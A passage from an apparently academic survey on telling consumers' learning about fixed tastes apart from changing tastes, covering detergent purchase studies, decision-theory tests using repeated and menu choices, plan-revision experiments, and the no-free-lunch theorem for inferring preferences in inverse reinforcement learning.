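Osborne estimated learning and switching costs together, using supermarket records from Sioux Falls between December 1985 and August 1988. The records cover 38,123 purchases by 1,693 households, but the model took a week to run, and Osborne estimated it on only 550 of the households. During this period, manufacturers launched the liquid detergents Cheer, Surf and Dash. These launches are useful because no household could have used the new brands before, whereas a researcher usually can't tell how much people had learned about an established brand before the records began.

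After buying one of the new brands for the first time, households chose something else on their next purchase 78% to 83% of the time. After later purchases of the same brand, they did so 62% to 70% of the time. Learning predicts this drop, but Osborne warns that prices could also produce it. Cheer and Surf were cheaper just after their launch, so bargain hunters may have bought them then and switched when the price rose, without learning anything about the brands. The model therefore allows households to differ in how much they care about price, as well as in their tastes, uncertainty and switching costs.

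The argument for separating learning from switching costs has two steps. First, long after a launch, most people who might like the new brand have tried it, so little learning remains, and the lasting effects of temporary price cuts show how large switching costs are. Second, Osborne assumes that these costs stay the same over time, so they can't explain why the share of buyers who repeat their purchase of a new brand rises in the months after its launch. Learning can explain it, because most early buyers are experimenting, while most later buyers have found that they like the brand.

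Osborne also assumes that a household learns everything about how well a brand suits it from one purchase. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the typical household went eight weeks between purchases and probably did at least one wash a week.

The estimates show both learning and switching costs. What households learned from their first purchase accounts for about 30% of the variation in their eventual tastes for Cheer, 82% for Surf and 87% for Dash. The rest comes from differences in how much they expected to like each brand before buying it. The average switching cost was equivalent to about $1.35 per bottle, or roughly 30% of the price. About 8% of households had a negative switching cost, meaning they preferred variety.

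Osborne then estimated the model again without switching costs and, separately, without learning. Without switching costs, the estimated variation in lasting tastes was often two or three times as large, because only lasting tastes could then account for households sticking with a brand for so long. Without learning, the estimates of tastes and switching costs hardly changed, but the predicted effects of price cuts did. In the full model, each 1% off Cheer's price at launch raises its sales by 6.7% immediately and by 0.84% in the next round of purchases. The corresponding figures are 3.7% and 0.30% without learning, and 4.4% and 0.09% without switching costs. Learning and switching costs reinforce each other, because some households try a brand in the hope of liking it, find that they don't, and keep buying it anyway to avoid the trouble of switching.

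These numbers depend heavily on modelling details. *Consumer Learning, Switching Costs, and Heterogeneity* (Osborne, 2007), an earlier version of the study, used the same records but grouped the detergents into 13 products instead of 30. It estimated that if households had known their tastes from the start, market share would have been 34% higher for Cheer, 24% for Surf and 58% for Dash, compared with 8%, 2% and 19% in the published version. The earlier version also found that ignoring learning overstates the later effect of an introductory price cut, while the published version found that it understates the effect. Both versions found learning and switching costs, so the existence of these effects is better supported than their estimated sizes.

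Using ten years of purchases by 28,724 American households, Bak (2019) reached a different conclusion about cough drops in *Essays on Dynamic Consumers' Brand Choice*. One test used packet size. Someone unsure about a new brand has a reason to buy a small packet first, even though large ones cost less per drop, whereas switching costs give no reason to change size. Households did buy smaller packets when they tried a new brand. Bak concluded that learning, not switching costs, explains repeat purchases of cough drops, and that only a household's first two purchases of a brand affect its later choices. The packet sizes are good evidence of learning, but they don't rule out switching costs, since both could affect a household's choices.

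### Adding a survey to the records

Estimates from a learning model can attribute long-standing preferences to learning. Suppose one household has always preferred Tide and another has always preferred Wisk, but the model assumes that both started with the same beliefs. The difference in their purchases can then be attributed to good experiences with Tide in one household and with Wisk in the other. Erdem and Keane had three years of data, and used the first two only to estimate what each household already believed at the start of the third. But a household that had settled on a brand long before might still look as if it had learned quickly.

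Shin, Misra and Horsky (2012), in *Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models*, combined a survey of consumers' brand preferences with supermarket records of the same people's purchases. The survey answers predicted purchases well. When the researchers added them to the model, the evidence for learning across the whole group fell considerably, and they concluded that models without such answers vastly overstate learning about everyday packaged goods. *Observed and Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity in Brand-Choice Models*, which also combined a survey with purchase records, found that the usual models overestimate brand loyalty too.

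This result need not contradict Osborne's, because people can know the established brands well and still have a lot to learn about a new one. Stated preferences can also come from earlier learning. Someone who says in a survey that they prefer Tide may have found this out by using it for ten years, so their answer shows only that they no longer need to learn it. If people answer the survey after making some of the purchases, their answers will include what those purchases taught them, and the model will understate learning.

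Another solution is to follow people from their first purchase. Xu, Bronnenberg and Klein (2017), in *The Relationship between Customer Value and the Timing of Adoption*, did this for boxed meals in the Netherlands, which were spreading quickly at the time. They studied 550 households and counted a household as new to boxed meals if it had bought none in the first half of 2001. Some of these households could have bought boxed meals years earlier, because the leading brand, Knorr, had sold them since 1987.

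### What a short record of outcomes can identify

Researchers had estimated learning models for decades before anyone worked out in general when the data determine the answer. Bunting, Diegert and Maurel (2024), in *Heterogeneity, Uncertainty and Learning*, prove such results for records that cover only a few periods but include both people's choices and the outcomes. One of their examples is a worker who chooses an occupation each year and receives a wage. In simplified form, the (logarithm of the) wage is

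effects of observed characteristics + a × K + b × U + luck,

where K is ability that the worker knows about and U is ability that the worker can only learn about from experience. Neither K nor U changes, and the researcher sees neither. The weights a and b can differ between occupations and years.

If nobody has private knowledge of their ability, so that K plays no part, the proof works by reweighting. Suppose 50 workers earn a low wage in their first year and 50 earn a high one, and that 10 of the low earners and 40 of the high earners stay in the occupation. High earners are then overrepresented among the stayers. Because a fifth of the low earners and four fifths of the high earners stayed, the researcher can restore the original balance by counting each low earner who stayed 5 times and each high earner who stayed 1.25 times. The stayers' reweighted second-year wages then show what all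 100 workers would have earned. The method requires that workers with the same recorded history don't decide whether to stay based on anything else that predicts their wages, but it doesn't require anything to be normally distributed.

Private knowledge breaks that condition, because a worker who knows they are talented may stay despite a bad first year. Bunting and colleagues show that the model is still identifiable if U and luck both follow normal distributions, whatever the distribution of K. The wages of workers with the same history are then a mixture of normal distributions, one for each level of K, and a mathematical result from 1985 makes it possible to recover those distributions from the mixture. Most learning models already assume normality for convenience, but here the proof depends on it. If luck were lopsided, researchers using this method could mistake the lopsidedness for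 private knowledge.

The proof also requires that each year's luck is independent of everything before it, and that U affects choices only through what the worker has already seen. It doesn't require workers to learn by Bayes' rule, so they can be overconfident or pay attention only to last year's wage. The results therefore separate what workers knew at the start from what they could still learn, without specifying how they learned it. To recover workers' preferences, researchers have to add assumptions about how workers choose.

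None of this solves the problem with detergent, because the proof requires data on outcomes as well as choices, and a supermarket's records include the brand and the price but not how the clothes came out. Ching and colleagues recommend collecting direct measures of people's experiences and expectations, which would help fill this gap.

### When use changes the taste

In all these learning models, a brand's true value to a household is fixed. Osborne's switching cost is a partial exception because it can represent loyalty from the last purchase, but that loyalty disappears as soon as the household buys something else. The lasting part is the match value, which is constant in the model.

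Osborne's model gives a household one value for Cheer before its first purchase and another afterwards, and treats the earlier value as a forecast of the later one. Purchases alone can't justify this assumption, because using Cheer might change the household's taste rather than reveal it. A household that knows exactly how much it likes Cheer today, but also knows that using it will change this liking by an unpredictable amount that averages zero, would make exactly the same choices. It would even have the same reason to experiment, since trying Cheer gives it the same chance of ending up with a brand it loves.

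Changes in taste probably don't always average zero, since we usually expect people to grow fonder of something with use or to tire of it. Learning should produce a trend only if people's beliefs start out wrong on average. Otherwise their estimates form a martingale, whose expected next value is its present value. Xu and colleagues found trends in the value that people placed on boxed meals and explained them by mistaken beliefs. In their model, new buyers overestimated Knorr and underestimated its rivals, then corrected both errors with experience. The same purchases could also come from people who grew tired of Knorr and came to like the others.

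The timing of changes in brand choice can sometimes help distinguish learning from a change in preferences. Learning how well a brand suits fixed preferences slows as evidence accumulates, and unless people forget, a break from the product doesn't change their estimate. An acquired taste may keep growing for years and fade during a break, while someone who is tired of a flavour may enjoy it again after a few months without it. Bak found that the effect of past purchases of cough drops weakened over time, and that households tended to tire of a brand they kept buying. Learning about fixed preferences explains neither finding unless people also forget. Bak attributes the early loyalty to learning and the later switching to satiation, which is a temporary change in taste.

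An experiment could separate learning from preference change more directly. Researchers could wash some of each household's own clothes in the new detergent and show half of the households the results before they had bought it. If people only need to learn how well the detergent works, the informed households should choose like experienced users from the start. If people come to like the detergent through months of use, seeing the clean clothes should make much less difference. Laboratory studies of how people discover their tastes give researchers more control, because the experimenter decides what there is to learn.

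## Tests that use repeated choices and choices among menus

The detergent records couldn't separate taste from belief partly because they showed only one series of purchases per household, made from whatever the shop stocked at the prices it charged. Decision theorists have asked what an analyst could learn from much better records, in which people choose repeatedly from every possible set of options and also choose which options to have available later. Such records can sometimes rule out the explanation that people are only learning about fixed tastes, but they can't confirm it.

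### What past choices reveal

Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, study people who always choose the option with the highest utility, but whose utilities change at random from one period to the next. Each person knows their current utilities and the analyst doesn't, so the choices look random only to the analyst. The analyst sees what share of a very large population picks each option from every menu (set of available options) after every history of earlier choices. The share who choose x from menu A in the first period is ρ₀(x; A). Among those people, the share who choose y from menu B in the second period is ρ₁(y; B | A, x).

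In this model, earlier choices predict later ones only because they carry information about a person's utilities, without changing those utilities. Heckman called this kind of dependence spurious. Frick and colleagues leave out habits and learning by trying things, though an extension of their model allows for both.

Like the model that Kashaev and colleagues tested, this one lets utilities change in any way, but data can still contradict it. Suppose two shops with similar customers sell ordinary milk and one brand of organic milk, and 80% of customers at each buy ordinary milk. One week the second shop also stocks another organic brand, which takes customers only from the first organic brand. Ordinary milk still sells to 80% of customers at both shops, so buying it reveals the same thing about customers' tastes at either shop. If the model is right, the ordinary-milk buyers from the two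 shops should make the same choices the next week, when both shops sell only the original two products. If they don't, merely seeing the extra brand may have changed what people like, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect.

Learning about a fixed utility and having tastes that tend to persist are both special cases of the general model. Choices from a single year can't distinguish either one from the general model. If 60% of people choose the opera over the ballet that year, they may have always preferred it, prefer it only that year, or only expect to like it more.

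### The test for learning

Suppose a woman values an evening at the opera at 4 this year, on a scale where getting nothing is worth 0 and a prize of £100 is worth 10. If she is learning about a taste that never changes, there is some fixed utility ũ that she doesn't fully know, and her present utility is her best estimate of it:

uₜ = E[ũ | Fₜ].

Here Fₜ is everything she knows in year t, and E[ũ | Fₜ] is the expected value of ũ given that knowledge. Next year she will still know what she knows now, and perhaps more. Averaging over everything she might learn therefore brings her back to her present estimate:

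E[uₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = E[ E[ũ | Fₜ₊₁] | Fₜ ] = E[ũ | Fₜ] = uₜ.

So her utilities form a martingale, because if she expected to value the opera more next year, she would already have reason to value it more now.

Suppose she expects that next year she will value the opera at either 2 or 8, with equal chance. The mean is 5, which is more than her current value of 4, so learning alone can't explain the change she expects. If she instead expects 1 or 7, with equal chance, the mean is 4, and learning alone could explain the change.

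She doesn't have to report these numbers, because Frick and colleagues express the condition as an axiom about choices. Let (x, y) be a plan, fixed today, that gives her x this year and y next year. The axiom is that

ρ₀((x, y); A) = 0 whenever A also contains (x, x) and (y, y),

leaving ties aside. In words, someone who is only learning never commits to a plan that varies if she could have either of its parts in both years. If she now thinks x is better than y, she should expect to go on thinking so on average, and should want x twice.

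Let x be a 45% chance of the £100, which is worth 4.5, and let y be the opera. The woman who expects 2 or 8 values the mixed plan at 4.5 + 5 = 9.5, the gamble in both years at 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 and the opera in both years at 4 + 5 = 9. She chooses the mixed plan, which violates the axiom. The woman who expects 1 or 7 values the mixed plan at 4.5 + 4 = 8.5, so she prefers the gamble in both years. Discounting next year wouldn't change either result.

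Frick and colleagues prove that learning is consistent with the choices if and only if this axiom holds, provided that people plan ahead with correct expectations and always rank some pair of outcomes the same way, such as more money over less. The axiom uses only first-year choices, so it is much easier to check than the rest of the theory.

A violation still needs interpreting, because it can occur even if the woman's liking for the opera has not changed. She may expect to be richer next year, so that £100 will be worth only 8 to her. She would then choose the gamble this year and the opera next year. The same could happen if next year's production had a better cast, unless the analyst counted that production as a different outcome.

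Mistaken beliefs don't invalidate the test as long as it uses each person's own expectations. The households that overestimated Knorr's boxed meals produced a downward trend that an analyst could see, but none of them would have predicted it for themselves. An analyst who used the population's actual average instead of each person's expectation could mistake people correcting an error for a change in their preferences.

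### Drifting tastes that look like learning

Passing the test shows much less than failing it, because a taste that changes by an amount averaging zero can look the same as one that is being discovered, as with the household that tries Cheer. If the woman's liking for the opera will actually rise or fall by 3 next year, with equal chance, her value is 4 now and will be 1 or 7, just as in the learning case.

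This holds for any finite number of years. If T is the last year, repeating the martingale condition from one year to the next gives

uₜ = E[u_T | Fₜ].

Her utility in every year is therefore the expected value of her utility in the last one. An analyst can call that last utility ũ, declare it to be her fixed and unknown taste, and treat all her earlier utilities as estimates of it. No choice she makes will contradict this. A taste that drifts unpredictably, with no expected trend, therefore looks exactly like learning about a final taste. (An endless series of years would help only if her taste could drift without limit.)

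The two stories do differ in how much she enjoys tonight's performance. If her taste is fixed, the evening is really worth 1 or 7 to her, and if it drifts, the evening is worth 4. But the analyst can't observe this difference, because the analyst sees only what she chose.

If the analyst can't offer plans for two years and can only watch her choose each year, the test becomes weaker still. Frick and colleagues call what remains consumption inertia:

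if ρ₀(x; A) > 0, then ρ₁(x; {x, y} | A, x) > 0 for every y in A.

The axiom requires only that some of the people who chose x choose it again when they could have y instead. The woman who expects to value the opera at 2 or 8 therefore passes this test. She chooses the 45% gamble over the opera this year, and there is an even chance that she will do so again. An analyst could still attribute her choices to learning by supposing that £100 will turn out to be worth about 13.3 and the opera about 2.7 if the opera disappoints her, and about 6.7 and 5.3 if it doesn't. The averages are then 10 for the prize and 4 for the opera, as learning requires. The same freedom to vary the worth of money weakened the bet on the restaurant's kitchen. She would fail only if she were certain to reverse her choice, as she would be if she expected to value the opera at 5 or 8.

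The axiom for persistent tastes, consumption persistence, compares people with different histories:

ρ₁(x; B | A, x) ≥ ρ₁(x; B | A, y),

where both x and y attracted some people in the first year and B contains nothing that wasn't in A. People who chose x last year must be at least as likely to choose it now as people who chose y. In the simplest case that satisfies it, each person keeps last year's taste with some probability and otherwise draws a new one at random from the same distribution as everybody else. If the probability of keeping it is 0.5 and 40% of people like the opera best, then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of last year's opera-goers choose it again, against 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the others.

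Learning about fixed preferences can make most people switch their choices, even though what they are estimating stays the same, so persistence is not a reliable sign of learning. Suppose half of a population thinks there is a 10% chance that the opera is better for them than the ballet by 19 points and a 90% chance that it is worse by 1. The opera is 1 point better on average, so they choose it. The other half thinks there is a 90% chance that the opera is better by 1 point and a 10% chance that it is worse by 19, so they choose the ballet. If all these beliefs are accurate and everyone learns the truth after the first year, 90% of each group switches.

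In an example from Frick and colleagues, 90% of the people who bought the leading brand buy it again, and so do 40% of the people who bought its rival. These figures satisfy both inertia and persistence, so the customers could be learning, have persistent tastes, or both.

Testing the full theory requires data that nobody has. One obstacle is that an early choice often determines which menus a person sees later, so most combinations of past choices and later menus never occur. Frick and colleagues use lotteries to address this. Suppose parents who choose one school can pick from three kinds of after-school care, and parents who choose another can pick from only two. To find out what the first group would do with only two kinds, the analyst can look at parents who applied to the first school but lost a random draw for places and went to the second, because losing a random draw does not depend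 on what they want. Even so, Deb and Renou (2021) reasonably call it a demanding requirement to observe choice probabilities in every possible choice problem.

### Keeping options open

The bet on the kitchen worked because an inspector could settle it. A bet on whether a woman will turn out to love the opera would not work, because only she would know and she could lie to win. *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) gives this as a reason to look instead at which options people want to have available later.

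In 1979 the economist David Kreps proposed that people who are unsure what they will want should prefer larger menus. Suppose that next year the opera is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7 to a woman, and a concert will certainly be worth 4. A ticket for either one has an expected value of 4. A voucher she can exchange for either is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.5, because she can choose after learning what the opera is worth to her. If she will give up something to get the voucher, she must think her ranking of the two might change.

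But the voucher is worth 5.5 whether she expects to discover a taste she already has or to acquire a new one, as long as she is content to act on the new one. A wish for flexibility is therefore good evidence that someone expects their preferences to change, but it doesn't indicate whether the change will be in taste or belief.

### Closing options off

People sometimes pay to have fewer options. The economist Robert Strotz suggested in 1955 that they do so when they foresee a change of taste that they don't welcome. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, set out to identify such people from their choices among menus. In their main example, a saver can put money into an account that stays locked for a period or into one that is always accessible. In terms of menus, suppose that

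{save} ≻ {save, spend} ∼ {spend},

where ≻ means "is preferred to" and ∼ means "is as good as". The saver would rather not have the option of spending. And since having both options is no better than being forced to spend, the saver evidently expects to spend if the money is within reach. So choices made today reveal what the saver expects to do later, and no one needs to ask.

The central axiom is that if a menu z combines two smaller menus x and y, the person is indifferent between z and at least one of them (z ∼ x or z ∼ y). For an ordinary planner, z is always as good as the better of the two. The axiom also allows z to be only as good as the worse one, as it is for the saver. The axiom applies to people who know exactly what they will want, so it excludes the opera-goer, whose voucher is better than either ticket alone. Neither theory neatly fits someone who thinks their tastes might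 change in a welcome or unwelcome way.

These choices show what people expect, and their expectations may be wrong. Gul and Pesendorfer propose a check for analysts who can also see what people later choose. Removing an option that the saver never later chooses should not change how much the saver values the menu. If it does, the saver has misjudged their own future behaviour.

Gul and Pesendorfer also point out that the saver's tastes may not change at all. In every period, the saver may prefer saving in the locked account to spending from the accessible one, and prefer either to leaving money untouched in the accessible account. On this reading, money within reach is a temptation, and resisting it is so unpleasant that giving in is better. The saver locks the money away today and would spend it tomorrow if they could, as someone with changing tastes would. Gul and Pesendorfer prove more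 generally that no finite set of choices can distinguish Strotz's changing tastes from a suitable model of temptation with constant tastes.

They prefer the second reading, in which tastes are constant, because it makes welfare easier to judge. If tastes change, a policy that discourages spending helps the saver by today's tastes and harms the saver by tomorrow's, so an economist has to choose which tastes to use. If tastes are constant, the policy helps if the saver would vote for it. This makes the economist's work easier, but it is hardly a reason to believe that the saver's tastes are constant.

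Noise can also lead people to prefer smaller menus. Frick and colleagues discuss a model by Ke in which people with constant tastes know that they sometimes pick the wrong option. They therefore benefit from removing inferior options in advance, much as someone might delete an old address to avoid sending a letter to it. The way analysts model noise can also make people appear to want commitment. Many statistical models add a random shock to the value of every action, including keeping one's options open. The standard version predicts that people choose the smaller of two menus up to half the time. It also predicts that people choosing between two graduate programmes will decide before visiting both more often than not, even when waiting has no disadvantage. Few real applicants would do that, so an analyst who fits such a model to decisions about waiting is likely to misjudge how patient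 people are.

Indifference also limits what choices among menus can reveal. Suppose the saver doesn't mind today whether they end up with a holiday or a bicycle. A menu with both is then exactly as good as either alone, whichever one the saver expects to choose. *On the identification of changing tastes* (Mihm and Ozbek, 2019) resolves identification problems in earlier work by assuming that people's rankings respect some dominance relation, however much their tastes change. For example, suppose that more money is always better. If £1 is added to the holiday, the saver now strictly prefers "holiday and £1" to the bicycle. If adding the bicycle to that menu makes it worse, the saver expects to choose the bicycle over the holiday and £1. If adding it makes no difference, they expect to take the holiday and £1.

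This method requires data on a person's preferences today over the sets of options they might face tomorrow. *Dynamic Choice and Consistent Planning*, a related working paper by Mihm and Ozbek, shows that these preferences uniquely identify the rankings the person expects to have. Comparing the expected rankings with the person's actual later rankings measures how naive the person was. But the method identifies only the changes that people anticipate, so it would miss a taste that takes someone by surprise.

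### Trying something to find out

In the models of Kreps and of Frick and colleagues, information arrives on its own. In Cooke's model, people learn what they like by trying things, which is closer to how they usually learn it. A person chooses a pair (c, A), where c is what they consume today and A is the menu they will choose from tomorrow.

In Cooke's example, Alice's wish for flexibility tomorrow depends on what she tries today. She knows how much she likes taking the bus to work but has never used Uber. If she takes the bus today, she doesn't care whether tomorrow's menu is {bus, Uber} or just {bus}, because she will have learned nothing. If she takes an Uber, she strictly prefers {bus, Uber}, in case she likes it. Riding with Lyft, a similar company, would also make her want both options if she thinks that people who like one tend to like the other.

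In the model, Alice learns exactly how much she likes something by consuming it once. The value of a pair is

W(c, A) = E[u(c)] + δ · E[ max over q in A of E[u(q) | u(c)] ],

where δ is the weight she gives to tomorrow. She gets the expected value of today's ride, and tomorrow she picks the best option in light of what the ride taught her. Suppose the bus is worth 5 and an Uber is worth either 0 or 8, with equal chance, and δ is 1. If she is going to walk to work from tomorrow on, she takes the bus, because 5 beats 4. If she will have the same choice tomorrow, taking the bus today is worth 5 + 5 = 10, while trying Uber is worth 4 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 10.5.

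Cooke shows that if Alice takes the bus on one occasion and an Uber on another, and the occasions differ only in the options she will have the next day, the switch is evidence that she is uncertain about her tastes. An observer might instead think her tastes had changed. Cooke's result is useful because researchers can more easily find out what options people expect to have than observe them choosing among menus.

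The reversals only partly identify what Alice thinks she might learn. To recover all of it, Cooke uses small menus that resemble financial options. Suppose Alice can try Uber and then either use it again or take a fallback worth k, for various values of k between 0 and 8. Her second day is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × k. Each extra point on the fallback adds half a point to the value of that day, which reveals that she thinks there is a 0.5 chance of liking Uber less than the fallback. By varying k, a researcher could trace out her whole range of expectations. The calculation needs a fixed scale, so Cooke assumes that one option is certainly the best and another certainly the worst, and that the difference in value between them never changes. In the restaurant example, the assumption about dollars provided the fixed scale.

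Cooke assumes that what Alice consumes today doesn't change the value of being committed to a particular option tomorrow. If riding in an Uber usually made people fonder of it, a commitment to use Uber tomorrow would be worth more after an Uber today than after the bus. Choices among pairs can reveal this effect, or boredom with whatever people have just used, and either would contradict the model. But the assumption is again only about averages, so it doesn't exclude rides that change Alice's taste without a predictable trend.

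### Separating views about the world from tastes

Alice is unsure only about herself, but a student choosing an internship may be unsure about which jobs she could get and which she would enjoy. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj 2018) extends the work of Frick and colleagues by letting the analyst also see what happens in the world, such as the student's grades or whether an internship led to a job offer. In each period the person has a belief about the world and a utility function, and either can change.

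An analyst can test whether only beliefs are changing by looking at choices between options whose outcomes are certain. Suppose the student's choice between two internships varies from term to term. If she would always pick a guaranteed job in finance over a guaranteed job in government, her taste is constant and only her beliefs about the internships have changed. If her choice between guaranteed jobs also varies, so does her taste, or her estimate of it. Duraj's result assumes that people make no mistakes, since random mistakes could also make choices between guaranteed jobs vary. It also assumes that a job is worth the same to her whatever the state of the world.

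Duraj can also tell when the student's tastes have settled. Suppose one option leads to a better result than another in every possible state, judged by her present tastes. Once her tastes have settled, adding the worse option to a menu that contains the better one has no value to her. While she is still unsure of her tastes, it may have value, because she might come to prefer it. For example, she would want to keep the guaranteed government job available in her first year and stop caring about it in her third. Comparing when two students reach this point shows whose tastes settle sooner.

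An analyst who sees what happens in the world can also check whether beliefs are accurate. Duraj imagines an employer who hires people from one group more often than equally able people from another. The employer may wrongly expect the second group to do worse, or may get less satisfaction from their success. Bets on the candidates' success could distinguish these explanations, as the bet on the kitchen did for the diner, and the analyst could compare the employer's beliefs with the records.

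However, no event in the world reveals how much the student likes finance. To distinguish learning about taste from changing taste, Duraj adapts a condition from an earlier version of Frick and colleagues' paper. The condition is that whatever she would choose today for this year, she would also choose today for next year. This is another form of the martingale test, and a taste that drifts without a trend still passes it. The test needs even more data than before, because the analyst must know how often each combination of choice and outcome occurs, from every menu and after every history.

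Deb and Renou show that an analyst can learn a lot from a few actual decisions if the people making them had the same information. In their example, two employers read the same applications. The first invites a man whom the second rejects, and the second invites a woman whom the first rejects. If both employers only want productive staff and draw the same conclusions from the applications, the less strict one should invite everybody the other invites. But the decisions about the man imply that the first employer is less strict, and the decisions about the woman imply the reverse. So at least one employer must apply different standards to men and women, which Deb and Renou describe as suggestive evidence of taste-based discrimination. The argument fails if the employers had private information, because unrestricted private information can explain any pattern of decisions.

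### Plans and second thoughts in experiments

Many experiments use a simpler design, in which people make a plan and later get a chance to revise it. In a well-known 1998 study, Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for the following week, and about 50% chose a healthy one. A week later they unexpectedly let people choose again, and only about 20% chose a healthy one. Researchers have usually taken this kind of shift as evidence of time inconsistency, meaning that people's tastes change as the moment approaches in a way they wouldn't have endorsed earlier.

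*Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that it is no such evidence. Suppose everyone knows there is a 20% chance that next week they will have overeaten and will want something healthy, making the healthy snack better by 5 points. Otherwise, the unhealthy snack will be better by 1 point. In advance, the healthy snack is better by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 points on average, so everyone plans to have it. A week later, 80% of them switch. If the healthy snack's advantage after overeating were 4 points instead of 5, people would be indifferent in advance, so half of them might well plan on the healthy snack, and the result would match the experiment exactly. None of these people regrets anything or would want to be held to the plan.

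For choices along a single dimension where each person has one favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it, only a complete reversal can rule out such an explanation. In a complete reversal, people rank one option above another in advance, and later every one of them ranks the two the other way. Researchers have rarely observed this. The result resembles consumption inertia, which also fails only if a reversal is certain, and for much the same reason. A small chance of a strong feeling in one direction can outweigh a large chance of a weak feeling in the other.

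The difficulty affects estimates as well as tests. Strack and Taubinsky consider people who plan to do half of a task on each of two dates but, when the first date comes, do an average of 45% and leave the rest. Economists use such data to estimate β, the weight people give to later burdens and benefits compared with immediate ones. A β below 1 means that they favour the present. The same data give values of β from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on assumptions about how quickly the work becomes tiring and when people find out how burdensome it will be on each date. These values range from an extreme bias towards the present to an extreme bias towards the future.

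Someone who foresees an unwelcome change in their preferences should accept an offer to commit in advance. But Strack and Taubinsky find that combining such offers with plans and revisions still doesn't let researchers tell changes in preferences from learning. Studies also suggest that people are only partly aware of their own inconsistency, whereas theories based on menus usually assume full awareness. It helps if the choices include something whose value people don't revise between the plan and the second choice, such as money to be paid far in the future, because researchers can then measure the other changes against it. Strack and Taubinsky think it is plausible that some recent experiments on work meet this condition.

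Other experiments come closer to the theory by letting people choose between menus. Suppose someone's ranking is {save} ≻ {save, spend} ≻ {spend}, so having both options is worse than being made to save but better than being made to spend. They may expect to resist temptation with some effort, or think there is some chance they will give in. Their choice when both options are available helps distinguish these cases, because someone who resists always saves. According to Frick and colleagues, a 2018 experiment by Toussaert used lotteries over menus to distinguish the two types. With lotteries, the experimenter can see both which menu people want and what they choose from a menu they didn't get to pick.

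The same method would suit the test for learning. An experimenter could offer people a choice between a new kind of music and a gamble for money, ask them to decide now for both this week and a week next year, and carry out one of the decisions at random. People who choose the gamble for this week and the music for next year expect to like the music more, relative to the gamble, than they do now, which learning about a fixed taste can't explain. People who make the same choice for both dates may be learning, or their tastes may be about to change in a direction they can't predict.

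## The no-free-lunch theorem for inferring preferences and rationality together

The tests that use repeated choices and menus mostly assume that people choose what they want, apart from occasional random mistakes. AI researchers often assume the same when they use inverse reinforcement learning to teach a machine what people want. This method infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function represents what an agent values by scoring outcomes or actions, much as a utility function does in economics. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well.

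According to Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest published application used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimates improved route quality by 16–24%.

Such methods usually assume that people pick the best option or follow the Boltzmann rule, and both assumptions fail when people make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumed the student was good at getting what they want might conclude that they wanted to lose sleep over a deadline and then miss it. Most of us would say the student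 underestimated the work. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could reach that kind of conclusion from behaviour alone, by inferring what people want and how well they pursue it at the same time.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

A policy is a rule saying what an agent does in each situation. Suppose a diner's policy, π, is to eat at the familiar restaurant on weekdays and the new one on Saturdays. The diner has a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner, p, is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including the diner's errors, biases and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function fit the diner if

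p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy π and how the environment works. Watching the diner for longer would give the observer no new information, so the only remaining task is to split π into p and R.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. This planner would send the diner to the new restaurant on Saturdays whether they loved it or hated it. The theorem also states that for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by definition.

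Three pairs of planner and reward function are especially easy to build from the policy:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the diner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing matters to them |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Every choice is perfect |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Every choice is the worst available |

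All three fit the diner's behaviour exactly, but an AI assistant would act very differently on each. If it accepted the first, it could book any restaurant. If it accepted the second, it should book whichever restaurant the diner would have booked, and if it accepted the third, it should stop the diner from going to that restaurant.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly an assistant could do if it can't rule out any reward function. A policy's regret is the best score achievable under the true reward function minus the policy's own score. According to the theorem, whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

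Suppose the assistant must book a single dinner. The largest possible regret is 2, from choosing a restaurant worth −1 when the other was worth 1. If it always books the new restaurant, it risks the full 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, half the maximum. So the assistant gets the best available guarantee by ignoring everything the diner has done. This guarantee only bounds regret in the worst case, which may be unlikely.

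Two other kinds of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. First, adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, doesn't change how anyone ranks their options. Second, a driver who always takes the motorway may like motorways or may just want to arrive early, but an observer who knows that the driver chooses well can find out which by watching on days when the motorway is jammed. When the planner is unknown, watching someone in more environments doesn't help, because the planner may behave differently in each one.

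### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often face many explanations that fit the data equally well, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't exclude the planners in the table, even though they look contrived.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that generates it. This length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation of the diner is a single character. They therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations, such as running a planner on a reward function or putting a minus sign in front of one, add at most a small number of bits, c, to a program.

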